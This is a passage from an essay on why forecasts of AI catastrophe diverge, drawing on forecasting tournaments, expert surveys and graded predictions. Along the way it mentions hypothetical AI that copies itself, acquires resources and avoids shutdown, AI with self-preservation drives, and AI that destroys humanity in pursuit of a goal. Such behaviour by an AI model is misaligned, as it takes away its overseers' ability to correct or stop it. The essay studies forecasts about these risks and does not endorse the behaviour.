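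Two people can read the same argument and only one accept it, so pointing to common sources doesn't answer this objection. We need to know which assumptions the two sides dispute and which they both take for granted. Several studies have investigated the source of the disagreement, and two of them had the sides talk to each other.

### Months of debate without agreement

The XPT brought superforecasters together with experts on AI, nuclear weapons, disease and other threats. Over four stages, they gave forecasts with written reasons and refined both in teams. They could win prizes for accurate forecasts and for explanations that made other people's forecasts more accurate. Nobody can yet check a forecast for 2100, so for distant questions the organisers used "reciprocal scoring", which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will say.

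Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) report in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that superforecasters and AI experts did not persuade each other much in four months of discussion, although both groups had an incentive to share their best arguments. At the end, the median estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was still 0.38 percent among superforecasters and 3 percent among AI experts.

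The persistent gap between the experts and the superforecasters is evidence against herding between the two groups. The students in Zurich moved towards one another within five rounds, just from seeing other people's answers. If the XPT's participants had been as ready to copy, months of contact should have closed much of the gap. This is weaker evidence against herding within each group, since people can copy members of their own group while ignoring the other. The two groups did come from different circles, with 42 percent of the experts having attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9 percent of the superforecasters.

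The size of the gap depends partly on the question. In *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks* (Rodriguez and Harris, 2024), Karger, one of the organisers, says the experts gave a 6 percent chance of extinction from any cause by 2100 and the superforecasters 1 percent. (Later in the interview he recalls these as the figures for AI alone, which seems to be a slip.) For a catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, they gave 20 and 9 percent. The experts' estimate was about six times the superforecasters' for extinction, but only about twice theirs for the catastrophe.

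Disagreement about when advanced AI will arrive doesn't explain the whole gap either. In a separate survey during the tournament, the superforecasters' median for extinction from AI was 0.225 percent. It rose to about 1 percent when they assumed that human-level or economically transformative AI would exist by 2070. That is still about a third of the experts' 3 percent, which didn't depend on that assumption.

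Karger and colleagues find the lack of movement puzzling if participants were weighing evidence carefully, because careful reasoners should usually move somewhat toward the views of equally competent opponents. They suggest that people looked for evidence to confirm their existing beliefs, and did so more freely when the forecast was too distant for a mistake to embarrass them. In support, they report that the strongest believers in AI risk made extreme forecasts for the long run but not for the short run, and overestimated how high other people's long-run forecasts would be.

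The first of these findings is weak evidence for their explanation. Anyone who thinks AI will become dangerous only when it is much more powerful will give low estimates for the near future and high ones for later, whether or not they are biased. The second finding is stronger evidence, because it suggests that the most worried participants thought their view was more widely held than it was, an easy mistake to make if most of one's colleagues hold the same view.

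The debate may also have been too poor to change minds. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, Peter McCluskey, a superforecaster more worried about AI than most, thought he knew as much about AI risk as any expert he met, and he noticed nobody with substantial expertise in machine learning. But he met only a small fraction of the participants. He also thought the organisers had spread the discussion too thinly over 59 questions. Another participant recalled that only about a third of their group joined the discussion.

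### Twenty-two people who disagreed

The Forecasting Research Institute tried again in April and May 2023, with fewer people and one subject. *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk*, by Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues, describes an "adversarial collaboration", in which opponents work together to find out why they disagree. The institute recruited 11 people concerned about AI and 11 sceptics. The participants spent eight weeks reading, forecasting and arguing, online and in video calls. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project and the median concerned participant 31.

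The participants estimated the probability that AI would cause an existential catastrophe by 2100. Such a catastrophe meant extinction, or a collapse that kept the world's population below a million, or its economy below a trillion dollars a year, for at least a million years. The concerned group's median fell from 25 to 20 percent, and the sceptics' median rose from 0.10 to 0.12 percent. Some of this small movement had little to do with the debate. Three of the six concerned participants who lowered their estimates said they did so because politicians and the public had begun to pay more attention to AI risk after the release of GPT-4.

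The gap between the groups shrank from a factor of 250 to about 170. The institute chose these people because they disagreed, so the gap doesn't measure how far apart forecasters usually are. The study is useful because it examines what they disagreed about. Rosenberg and colleagues considered four hypotheses.

| Why the two sides might disagree | What the study found |
|---|---|
| They haven't engaged with each other's arguments | Moderate evidence against. Each side could summarise the other's arguments well |
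| They expect different things to happen by 2030 | Explains little of the gap |
| They expect different things in the long run | Substantial evidence for |
| They see the world differently in ways that go beyond AI | Evidence for |

To test the second hypothesis, the participants looked for cruxes, meaning questions whose answers by 2030 would change their minds. One of the best was whether METR or a similar group would find that AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid being shut down. Rosenberg and colleagues calculated that learning the answer would, on average, narrow the 22.7-percentage-point gap between a typical pair of opponents by only about 1.2 points.

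This figure is so small because the sceptics thought such a finding was unlikely. Karger told Rodriguez and Harris that the sceptics gave it only about a 1 percent chance of happening, though it would raise their estimate from 0.1 to 1 percent if it did. They therefore expected their estimate to be almost the same in 2030. A single event could still bring the two sides closer if it surprised one of them.

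The two groups' long-run forecasts were unexpectedly close. The concerned group saw a 40 percent chance of at least one very bad outcome from AI over the next thousand years, and the sceptics saw a 30 percent chance. These outcomes included extinction, the loss of half the population, and very low human well-being. The sceptics therefore also see a serious risk, but they expect AI to take much longer to become the main force shaping the future. Their median date for this was 2450, compared with 2045 for the concerned group.

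The figures of 30 and 40 percent support only limited conclusions. They cover more kinds of disaster and a longer period, so we can't tell how much each change contributed to the agreement. Many participants also said they had little confidence in such distant forecasts, and people who know very little about a question can easily give similar answers.

The two groups' worldviews differ in what they expect before looking at any details. The sceptics started from the observation that the world usually changes slowly, which makes the rapid extinction of humanity unlikely. The concerned group started from what happened to other species, such as the large mammals of most continents, when a more intelligent one arrived. This group was also more willing to trust theoretical arguments with many steps. If these starting points determine each side's estimate, most of the detailed evidence it collects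 will make little difference.

The XPT results also suggest that the disagreement extends beyond AI. Karger says that people's beliefs about different risks were correlated, which could reflect a general view of how fragile the world is.

The way each group was selected may also have led its members to share errors. Staff at Open Philanthropy, which paid for the study, and others in the effective altruism community suggested the members of the concerned group. Nine of the 11 sceptics were superforecasters, and most superforecasters earned that title in one series of tournaments on world politics. People who expect little change often do well in such tournaments, so the selection may favour people who underestimate rapid change, though the study doesn't test for this.

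For each side, one of the most informative questions was whether its own peers would change their minds about AI risk. Rosenberg and colleagues think this is probably more because a change of mind among trusted people would signal important new information than because anyone wants to conform. Either way, if a few people changed their estimates, many others on the same side could follow.

### Tools or agents

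The survey of 111 AI experts in *Why do Experts Disagree on Existential Risk and P(doom)?* also found two clusters of beliefs. In the first, "AI as a controllable tool", people who think future AI systems will be tools without goals of their own also tend to think that we can always turn them off and that warnings of catastrophe are overstated. The second, "AI as an uncontrollable agent", combines the belief that advanced AI will develop drives for self-preservation and control with the belief that technical researchers should be concerned about catastrophic risks.

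If people acquire these beliefs as a package, counting the arguments on each side will be misleading. A respondent who makes three points against AI risk may base all three on a picture of AI as ordinary software.

However, the beliefs in each package are only loosely connected. The survey's diagram links any two beliefs with a correlation of at least 0.25, and at 0.25, one belief accounts for only about 6 percent of the variation in the other. Before reading anything about AI safety, 43 percent of respondents agreed that catastrophic risks are overstated, and 77 percent agreed that technical researchers should be concerned about them. At least a fifth of these AI experts must therefore have agreed with both statements, although the statements belong to opposite packages.

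The sample could also exaggerate the divide. Only about 10 percent of the 1,090 people who received the survey by email replied, and those with strong opinions on AI safety may have been more willing to do so. Safety researchers made up about 9 percent of respondents, and most of them had taken part in the same fellowship in Cambridge. They disagreed much more strongly than the others with the claim that we can always turn AI off, so this small group may have strengthened some of the correlations.

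The survey's abstract gives 21 percent as the share who had heard of instrumental convergence, but in the detailed results this is the share who knew the term well or fairly well. Another 63 percent had never heard of it or knew only the name. Yet 51 percent agreed that advanced AI would develop drives for self-preservation and control, which means many people accepted something like the idea without knowing the term well.

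Severin Field, who ran the survey, suggests that some scepticism comes from unfamiliarity with such ideas, but an experiment within the survey gives that explanation little support. Each respondent read one of four short texts, chosen at random. Three warned about AI or other powerful technologies, and the fourth was an ordinary news article about AI that didn't mention existential risk. Opinions hardly changed, and the small shift towards concern could have been due to chance. The experiment was a limited test, though, because reading a five-minute text is a poor substitute for knowing the subject.

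### Disagreement between forecasters and doubt within them

Even a wide range of estimates can leave out much of the uncertainty that forecasters themselves report. On many questions, LEAP participants give a best guess and a lower and higher value that reflect their own uncertainty. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) combined the experts' answers and found that disagreement between forecasters accounted for 51 percent of the total variation, and uncertainty within individual forecasters for the other 49 percent.

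Suppose forecasters' best guesses for the date of some event have a standard deviation of 10 years, and each forecaster's own uncertainty also has a standard deviation of 10 years. The two variances add, so the total standard deviation is about 14 years. Someone who looks only at the best guesses will underestimate the uncertainty by almost a third. An error that all the forecasters share would increase neither the spread of their best guesses nor their individual uncertainty.

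These results come from LEAP's first three waves, which covered AI progress, science and the adoption of AI. They don't show how much of the variation in p(doom) comes from disagreement between forecasters and how much from each forecaster's own doubt, since a single probability of catastrophe already includes some of that doubt.

Profession also explains little of the disagreement among LEAP's forecasters. Murphy and colleagues found no systematic differences between computer scientists, economists, industry professionals and policy specialists, and superforecasters mostly agreed with the experts. Yet the experts disagreed widely with one another on some questions. A quarter of them thought that AI-discovered drugs would bring in most of the revenue from newly approved American drugs in 2040, while another quarter put the share below 10 percent.

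In the XPT, too, experts and superforecasters often agreed about AI developments in the next few years but disagreed about extinction. They seem to disagree mostly about how likely powerful AI is to lead to catastrophe, a question on which there is little to measure. Results so far don't favour either side, since accuracy on resolved questions had almost no correlation with views on long-term risk, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*.

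### How two camps can produce a wide range

A wide range of forecasts can contain little information. Suppose 100 people forecast the year in which AI will first run a large company without human help. Fifty of them extend the same trend, and their answers are spread evenly from 2033 to 2037. The other fifty compare AI with electricity, which took decades to change how factories worked, and their answers are spread evenly from 2069 to 2073.

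The 40-year spread in the answers comes mostly from a split between two camps, whose centres are 36 years apart. Within each camp, forecasters differ by at most four years. At least one camp's centre must be wrong by 18 years or more, so nearly all of that camp's error is shared. If errors have a correlation of 0.99 within each camp and none between the camps, the effective number of forecasters is about 2.

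The median is also very sensitive to whom the organisers invite. The table shows how it changes when they add 20 people from one camp or the other.

| People in the early and late camps | Range | Median | Average | Effective number |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 and 50 | 2033–2073 | 2053 | 2053 | About 2 |
| 70 and 50 | 2033–2073 | 2037 | 2050 | About 2 |
| 50 and 70 | 2033–2073 | 2069 | 2056 | About 2 |

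When the two camps are equal in size, the median is a year that nobody chose. Inviting 20 more people from the early camp moves the median 16 years earlier and the average only three, although the new people bring almost no new information. A median is a poor summary when the answers form two groups of similar size with nobody in between, even though people often prefer medians because a few extreme answers can't distort them.

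The effective number can fall below 2 if the two camps also share an assumption, such as that no war will interrupt the supply of computer chips. If this gave the camps' errors a correlation of 0.5, the effective number would be about 1.3, even though the answers still covered 40 years.

Real forecasters do not divide this neatly. The Forecasting Research Institute notes that members of the same group in the adversarial collaboration disagreed about which dangers from AI were most likely, as well as how likely they were. Many people in Field's survey agreed with statements from both packages, which also suggests that opinion is more continuous than in the example. There are therefore probably more than two independent views about AI catastrophe, but nobody has measured the number.

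### Which assumptions does the range reflect?

A more reassuring possibility is that the range is wide because forecasters have noticed the doubtful assumptions and are arguing about them. In the adversarial collaboration, the two sides disagreed about how soon AI would far exceed human abilities, how often it would develop goals that could lead to extinction, whether killing everyone would still be hard for it, and how well society would respond. Several of these points correspond closely to the premises of the power-seeking argument. Someone who takes estimates of both 0.12 percent and 20 percent seriously is already allowing for the possibility that this argument is badly wrong.

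This seems right for the assumptions that the two sides dispute, and it is the best reason not to treat all AI risk estimates as copies of one view. But the estimates within each side may still not be independent, since the concerned participants may all rely on one argument and the sceptics on one expectation of slow change.

The reassuring reading also leaves out the beliefs both sides share. The median sceptic gave a 90 percent chance, and the median concerned participant 88 percent, that by 2100 AI would outperform people at mental work in more than 95 percent of economically relevant fields. Suppose the real chance is only half as high, and AI can't cause an existential catastrophe without reaching this level. If nothing else changed, the concerned group's catastrophe estimate should fall from 20 percent to about 10 percent, and the sceptics' from 0.12 percent to about 0.06 percent.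 Both original estimates would be twice as high as they should be, but they would still differ by a factor of about 170.

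## Have AI forecasters been wrong together?

Comparing the five faulty thermometers from the first section with an accurate one would show that they were wrong, however closely they agreed. Forecasts can be checked in a similar way once a question resolves, meaning that its answer is known. If nearly all the forecasts were too low, or nearly all too high, the forecasters probably shared an error. Shared arguments and close friendships are reasons to suspect such an error, but only known answers show its size and direction.

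Waiting to see whether a catastrophe happens won't test the forecasts soon enough to be useful. Someone who gives a 30 percent chance of extinction by 2100 and someone who gives 0.3 percent can both expect people to be alive in 2030, so neither learns much if people survive until then. The questions that resolve sooner are about AI progress, such as test scores, company revenues and the dates of particular achievements. Progress affects the risk, but a forecaster who correctly predicts how fast AI improves can still be wrong about whether it will seek power.

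### The first results from the 2022 tournament

In September 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute published an analysis of the 38 of 172 XPT questions that had resolved. Some concerned benchmarks, which are fixed sets of problems for comparing AI systems. MATH contains competition mathematics problems, MMLU has multiple-choice questions on dozens of academic subjects, and QuALITY has questions about long passages of text. Participants also forecast when an AI system would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school students. AI systems reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025.

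The table shows the probability each group gave beforehand to the results that occurred, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*.

| Result | Experts' probability | Superforecasters' probability |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Olympiad gold by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
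| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Both groups expected slower progress than occurred, and the superforecasters were further off.

On climate technology, both groups made the opposite error and expected too much progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million tonnes and the experts 0.60 million.

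The forecasters therefore didn't underestimate technology in general. In both fields the experts expected faster change than the superforecasters did, which made them more accurate on AI but less accurate on climate. Over all 38 questions the two groups were almost equally accurate.

Individual forecasters did much better than educated members of the public, but they didn't beat the simple rules of predicting no change or predicting that the current trend would continue. The rules did well partly because many questions were about rare events that didn't happen or about things that change slowly.

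Taking the median of the participants' forecasts improved accuracy considerably, but not enough to beat the rule of extending the trend. This fits the model of common and private errors. But the institute scored all the topics together, so the result doesn't show how much the median improved the AI forecasts.

### Newer forecasts that AI has overtaken

LEAP's forecasters have also underestimated AI progress on some questions. In November and December 2025, they predicted the best score any AI system would achieve on the hard problems in LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, the median expert forecast was 14 percent for 2026 and 33 percent by the end of 2030. After the survey closed, OpenAI's GPT-5.2 scored 33 percent.

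The benchmark's problems change over time, and GPT-5.2 got this score on the set from the third quarter of 2025. Future models may score lower on later sets, but the institute says the 2026 question will resolve at 33 percent or more regardless.

A reader pointed out that the set had only 15 hard problems. GPT-5.2 solved five, while a score of 14 percent would have meant solving about two. The four best models at the time of the survey had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. The experts' forecast of the record was clearly too low, but five solved problems are weak evidence of how good the model is. A model that can solve only a quarter of such problems would still solve five or more out of 15 about 31 percent of the time.

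In LEAP's April and May 2026 survey, the panel forecast METR's measure of task length at 80 percent success. The record was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports median forecasts for the end of 2026 of 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model.

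That result had already passed the public's forecast. If task length kept doubling about every four months, it would have passed the other two forecasts by around the end of May. But the question covers the whole year, so it's too early to count this as a miss.

Forecasters may be adjusting. The same wave repeated a question from mid-2025 about how much AI will matter by 2040, on a ten-level scale where electricity is at level 8 and agriculture at level 9. Among people who answered both times, the experts' average rose by 0.20 levels and the superforecasters' by 0.39. Individual forecasts moved in both directions, with 15 percent of the participants raising theirs by more than one level and 11 percent lowering theirs by more than one.

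### Forecasters who expected too much

In April 2025 Kokotajlo, Lifland and others at the AI Futures Project, a forecasting organisation, published *AI 2027*. It is a detailed scenario in which AI takes over software research and becomes far more capable than people within about three years. In early 2026 the AI Futures Project graded the scenario's predictions for 2025 in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* and estimated that progress on measurable quantities was at about 65 percent of the scenario's pace. At that rate, a year of progress in the scenario takes about 18 months in reality.

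One of the clearest misses was the scenario's forecast for SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. The best score was forecast to rise from 72 to 85 percent by mid-2025, but it reached 74.5 percent. OpenAI's annualised revenue, though, reached about $20 billion, slightly more than the scenario's $18 billion.

The 65 percent depends on how the graders combined the predictions. They first grouped the predictions by subject, because seven of the 15 were about computing power. Counting each prediction equally instead gives an average of 75 percent and a median of 84 percent. In August 2026 they graded the scenario again, and *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) gives roughly 70 to 90 percent, with 75 percent as the working figure. They had dropped some old predictions, including the benchmark scores for mid-2025, so the higher figure doesn't necessarily mean that AI sped up.

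The forecasters graded their own scenario, which gave them some reason to be generous, although they reported several clear misses. The scenario also had AI advancing faster than some of its authors expected. Lifland's median date for AI that codes better than the best humans was 2030, while the group's model gave December 2028. He had moved his forecast later to allow for undiscovered mistakes in the model, and now thinks 2030 looks more accurate.

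A larger group with similar views did better. At the end of 2024 and in early 2025, 421 people answered a survey run by the AI Digest, a website that explains AI progress. Half expected machines to do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2030, and three-quarters thought there was more than a 10 percent chance that this would lead to something as bad as human extinction. The table shows some of their median forecasts for the end of 2025, from Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress*.

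| Question | Median forecast | Result |
|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software problems) | 88% | 80.9% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 40% | 40.7% |
| OSWorld (simple computer tasks) | 60% | 72.6% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity tasks) | 62% | 82% |
| Annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI combined | $16 billion | $30.4 billion |
| Americans who call computers or technology the country's most important problem | 2% | 0.625% |

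These forecasters guessed too low on some questions and too high on others, and people who expected human-level machines by 2030 were about as accurate as those who expected them later. Forecasting one year ahead is also much easier than forecasting three, so the survey doesn't show that this group would have beaten the XPT's participants in 2022.

Part of the large error on revenue may have come from the survey itself. It gave a starting figure of $4.7 billion, which included an outdated number for OpenAI. The correct figure at the end of 2024 was about $6.4 billion. Many respondents multiplied the starting figure by two or three, so their forecasts would all have been too low even if they had had no contact with each other. But three times the correct figure is only $19.2 billion, so most of the error came from expecting too little growth.

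### Did the combined range contain the results?

If different groups make different mistakes, their combined range could contain the truth even when each group's own range misses it. This is hard to test because the groups mostly answered different questions in different years. The XPT's participants made their forecasts before OpenAI released ChatGPT, while *AI 2027* appeared more than two years afterwards.

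LEAP and the model behind *AI 2027* both forecast METR's 80 percent time horizon for the end of 2026, which is a rare overlap. LEAP's medians are between 3 and 3.5 hours. The *AI 2027* model, when set to match the scenario's pace, gives about 120 hours, or three working weeks. If the record continues to double every four months from its level in May, it will be about 12 hours at the end of the year. Both forecasts would then be badly wrong, in opposite directions.

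But METR's current tasks may be too short to measure such a result. The 120 hours also come from a model set to an especially fast pace, and LEAP's medians leave out what each forecaster considered possible. A range as wide as 3 to 120 hours is also likely to contain the result, but it gives almost no help to someone planning for that result.

In a simpler example, the forecaster Nate Silver expected AI to match the best human forecasters in 10 to 15 years, while the economist Tyler Cowen expected one to two, as the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future* recounts. An analysis in July 2026 suggested that AI systems had matched superforecasters, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*. Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, reports that ten professional forecasters outscored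 a team of the ten best AI systems, but by so little that it could easily be chance. Silver's estimate was much too late, and Cowen's was close. Their combined range was useful because they disagreed, although it also included years three to nine, which neither had chosen.

Combining groups' forecasts doesn't help when the groups err in the same direction. In the XPT, the two groups' median forecasts for the cost of hydrogen were $3.50 and $4.50, and the true cost was well above both. Both groups also underestimated AI performance on every benchmark in the first table.

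Judging forecasters only by their median can make them look more mistaken than their full forecasts were. Whether a result falls outside a group's range depends on how wide we make that range. Suppose the percentages in that table are the chances of AI doing at least as well as it did, and a group's range leaves out the most extreme 5 percent at each end. The experts' range then contains all four results. The superforecasters' range contains the three benchmark scores but not the Olympiad gold medal, which they had given a 2.3 percent chance.

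### Several misses can have one cause

If the four AI results in the XPT were independent, both the superforecasters and the experts would look like very poor forecasters. The superforecasters' probabilities would imply a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four would happen, and the experts' would imply about 1 in 500.

But the results weren't independent, because better language models tend to raise scores on many tests at once. In the extreme case, a single trend would determine all four results. The chance of all four happening would then equal the chance of the least likely one, which was 2.3 percent for the superforecasters and 8.6 percent for the experts. A result with a chance of about 1 in 12 is only mildly surprising, so the experts may have been unlucky once rather than wrong four times. The real situation is somewhere between full independence and a single trend, and the superforecasters'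 record looks poor even if we assume a single trend, which is more favourable to them.

Forecasts of spending may have been a common cause of the errors. *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs* compares the tournament's forecasts with estimates by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI trends. The superforecasters expected spending on training AI models to grow by 6 to 11 percent a year and the experts expected 6 to 20 percent, while Epoch's range was 34 to 91 percent. Over three years, 11 percent annual growth increases spending by a factor of 1.4, and 34 percent by a factor of 2.4. Some teams had argued that training costs had been stable for years and that large companies were cutting costs.

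Anyone who expected so little growth in spending would probably have expected slower progress on every benchmark. But nobody has shown that this is why the participants were wrong, and Epoch's figures are estimates too. The two groups also expected slower improvement in training methods than Epoch did, so their spending forecasts explain at most part of the error.

In a review quoted in a reader's comment on *Grading AI 2027’s 2025 Predictions*, the blogger Scott Alexander traces the mistake in Cotra's influential biological anchors report to her estimate of algorithmic progress. She assumed that better algorithms would make training about 30 percent more efficient each year, but the real rate was about 200 percent. Her estimate came mainly from one paper about an image-recognition task on which most of the easy improvements had already happened. She also made several smaller errors in the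 same direction.

Cotra had said she was least certain about this part of her model. But the forum users who deferred to her on timelines may have adopted the mistake without hearing of the paper it came from.

Earlier misses add less evidence than they seem to. Grey and Segerie report that experts greatly underestimated progress on MATH and MMLU in 2021, and that forecasters did so again in a follow-up contest for 2023. The XPT also used both benchmarks, and the forecasts cover overlapping years, so the three exercises partly recorded the same burst of progress. *Frontier AI Forecasting Has a Measurement Problem* (2026) found a similar problem in the data forecasters use, where many repeated observations depend on a few sources.

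### Why surprises can look more common than they are

Forecasts that are too low can be proved wrong before the deadline, but forecasts that are too high usually can't. If a model scores 33 percent in January, a forecast that the record for 2026 would be 14 percent is already wrong, while a forecast of 60 percent can't be proved wrong until the year ends. Anyone who checks the forecasts halfway through will therefore find more underestimates than overestimates, even if forecasters make both equally often. The Olympiad question is another example, since it resolved in 2025 only because AI won gold.

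Forecasters also tend to choose benchmarks that are new and difficult. A score that starts at 2 percent can rise much further than it can fall, and a record score never falls. Organisations then have good reason to write about the largest surprises, because readers find them interesting. The institute began its article on one wave with LiveCodeBench Pro, though the wave also covered hiring, company values and data centres, and most of those questions hadn't resolved.

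Cotra's forecasts for 2026 show how hard it is to judge the pace of AI progress halfway through a year. In January she chose five tasks that she thought AI had about an 80 percent chance of doing by December, and five harder ones with about a 20 percent chance. Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026) gives her mid-August assessment that AI was reaching such milestones 30 to 50 percent faster than she had predicted. Progress was furthest ahead of her forecast in mathematics and roughly on track in organising events and making videos.

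Cotra's probabilities imply that AI should do about five of the ten tasks by the end of the year. By August she considered two clearly done (completing a Pokémon game and solving the hardest Olympiad problem) and one probably done. A fourth, writing a paper good enough for a top mathematics journal, seemed done "in spirit", although AI might not yet be able to write up the proof well. Three or four out of an expected five is close to what her forecast implied for seven and a half months, so the count alone doesn't show that she was too cautious. She also notes that she chose tasks partly because they were easy to specify, which makes them easier for AI.

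These effects can't explain every miss. The 2025 survey's forecasts of benchmark scores had a fixed date, and they were still too low on Cybench and OSWorld. But they were too high on SWE-bench Verified and almost exactly right on FrontierMath, a much more mixed record than the best-known surprises suggest.

### What the misses imply about catastrophe

When AI progresses faster than forecasters expected, they have reason to expect dangerous AI sooner, but less reason to change their view of what it would do. A sceptic who thinks people will always be able to switch AI off could have underestimated progress on every benchmark and still hold that belief.

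The survey's questions on dangerous abilities are somewhat more relevant to catastrophe. The median respondent gave a 30 percent chance that OpenAI would raise its risk rating for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats from medium to high during 2025, and it did. Many had doubted that AI could give a non-expert meaningful help in creating such a threat. But the rating is a company's judgment about what its models can do, and we can't infer from an increase in those abilities how often people will use them to cause a disaster.

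We also can't just trust the p(doom) of the XPT forecasters who have been most accurate so far, because the Forecasting Research Institute found almost no link between accuracy and views on long-term risk. The accuracy scores covered all subjects, so someone who was right about AI could still have ranked low because of poor forecasts about hydrogen or nuclear weapons.

More XPT questions will resolve in 2030, including whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will say that artificial general intelligence exists. The experts gave this a 9 percent chance and the superforecasters 1 percent. If he says it does, both groups will have underestimated AI again, but their 2022 forecasts on this question had many of the same causes as their earlier mistakes.

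## How can estimates from 1 to 99 percent still leave possibilities out?

Resolved forecasts can reveal a shared mistake only on questions that somebody thought to ask. If nobody has thought of a danger, there will be no forecast about it to check, and the forecasters' record will look as good as before.

Suppose ten people estimate the chance that a ship will sink on its next voyage. They all consider storms and icebergs, and they disagree so much about the weather that their answers range from 1 to 99 percent. None of them has thought of a fire in the cargo, so even this wide range of estimates leaves out that danger.

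AI catastrophe estimates can have the same gap. A p(doom) figure adds up the chances of every way a forecaster imagines AI could cause a catastrophe, after allowing for the ways people might prevent it. The range of figures shows how differently forecasters weigh the possibilities they considered, but not what those possibilities were.

### When the argument behind an estimate is unsound

Some people feared that new particle accelerators could destroy the Earth, for example by creating a black hole, and physicists calculated that the risk was tiny. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that such a calculation gives the probability of disaster only if the argument behind it is sound. Let X be the disaster and A the statement that the argument is sound. The full probability is

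P(X) = P(X|A) P(A) + P(X|not A) P(not A).

P(X|A) means the probability of X if A is true. The second term covers the case in which the argument is unsound and the disaster happens anyway. Suppose a report puts the risk at one in a billion. If there is a one in a thousand chance that its argument is unsound, and a one in a thousand chance of disaster in that case, the full probability is just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

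Flawed arguments are common enough to matter when estimating risk. An influential safety analysis for an American particle accelerator used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk from one kind of disaster below two in a billion per year. If each step had a 1 in 10,000 chance of containing a mistake, the analysis would have about a 0.3 percent chance of containing at least one, which is more than a million times the risk it calculated. *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) mentions a physicist who spoke of probabilities below 10⁻⁴⁰, which no human argument is reliable enough to support on its own.

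The American accelerator had already run for five years when two researchers found a gap in the case for its safety. The case relied on the Earth and Moon having survived similar collisions in nature. But people can only find themselves on a planet that has survived, however dangerous such collisions are. The corrected upper limit on the risk was lower than the original, so a flaw in an argument for safety doesn't necessarily mean there is danger.

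Ord and colleagues say that the second term matters mainly for very low and very high estimates. If an argument is almost certainly sound, the correction might change 10 percent only to 10.001 percent. But arguments about what future AI systems will do are much less secure than calculations in physics, so the correction could be large for any estimate.

Suppose two forecasters rely on the same argument about AI. One thinks it implies a 99 percent chance of catastrophe and the other a 1 percent chance. Neither has considered that the argument might be unsound. The table shows how their estimates change under different assumptions, given a 10 percent chance of catastrophe if the argument is unsound.

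| Assumption | First forecaster | Second forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| The argument is sound and complete | 99% | 1% |
| It has a 20% chance of being unsound | 81% | 2.8% |
| It is unsound | 10% | 10% |
| It is sound but omits a separate danger with a 20% chance of causing a catastrophe | 99.2% | 20.8% |
| It is sound but omits a safeguard that would prevent half of all catastrophes | 49.5% | 0.5% |

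If the argument is unsound, both estimates change, and a disagreement that seemed to cover almost every possibility disappears. The forecasters might still disagree about the remaining risk, but neither has estimated it. Including a danger that the argument omits would raise both estimates, and including an omitted safeguard would lower them. Forecasters wouldn't discover any of these problems by putting new numbers into the same argument.

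The formula also shows what the most extreme AI estimates require if the reasoning behind them could be flawed. If LeCun's reasoning has even a 1 percent chance of being flawed, the risk in that case must be below 1 percent for his total to stay under 0.01 percent. If Yampolskiy's reasoning has a 5 percent chance of being flawed, humanity's chance of surviving in that case must be below 20 percent for his total to stay above 99 percent. Either condition could hold, but each would need its own argument.

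### Dangers that nobody in the group has thought of

The philosopher Kyle Stanford argued in his 2006 book *Exceeding Our Grasp* that scientists have repeatedly failed to think of theories that fit their evidence well and that later scientists accepted. He calls these theories unconceived alternatives. Darwin, for example, explained inheritance by supposing that the parts of a parent's body send tiny particles to its reproductive organs. According to Stanford, Darwin never considered that parent and child might resemble each other because both grew from the same inherited material. Scientists often defend a theory by ruling out its rivals, which works only if the right theory is among those they have considered.

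A range of estimates can miss the true value if every estimate in it relies on the same wrong assumption. In the nineteenth century, Lord Kelvin used the Earth's temperature and the way heat moves through rock to estimate that the planet was between 20 and 40 million years old. It is about 4.5 billion years old. Ord and colleagues attribute the error to radioactive decay, which heats the Earth from inside and was unknown when Kelvin made his estimates. His range allowed for uncertainty about temperatures and rocks but not for an unknown source of heat.

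Experts can also overlook something they could have considered. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test predicted an explosion of 4 to 8 megatons, but it reached 15. They understood the relevant physics but left out the contribution of one form of lithium, which supplied most of the energy.

People who learned a subject from the same examples are likely to miss the same possibilities, because they often look for new ones by varying those they know. In one famous thought experiment, an AI told to make paperclips destroys humanity to get more material. In another, an AI asked to prove a mathematical theorem uses up the Earth's resources to build computers. Kasirzadeh (2024), in *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, points out that in both, an AI with a harmless goal does terrible things to achieve it. A student who knows both examples has learned one way for AI to go wrong, and may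 think of a third much like them.

Stanford's argument doesn't show how many possibilities AI forecasters have missed, or whether those would raise or lower the risk. We also can't list today's unconceived alternatives, because nobody has thought of them yet. We can only examine possibilities that got little attention at first and check whether earlier estimates left them out.

### Catastrophes without a sudden takeover

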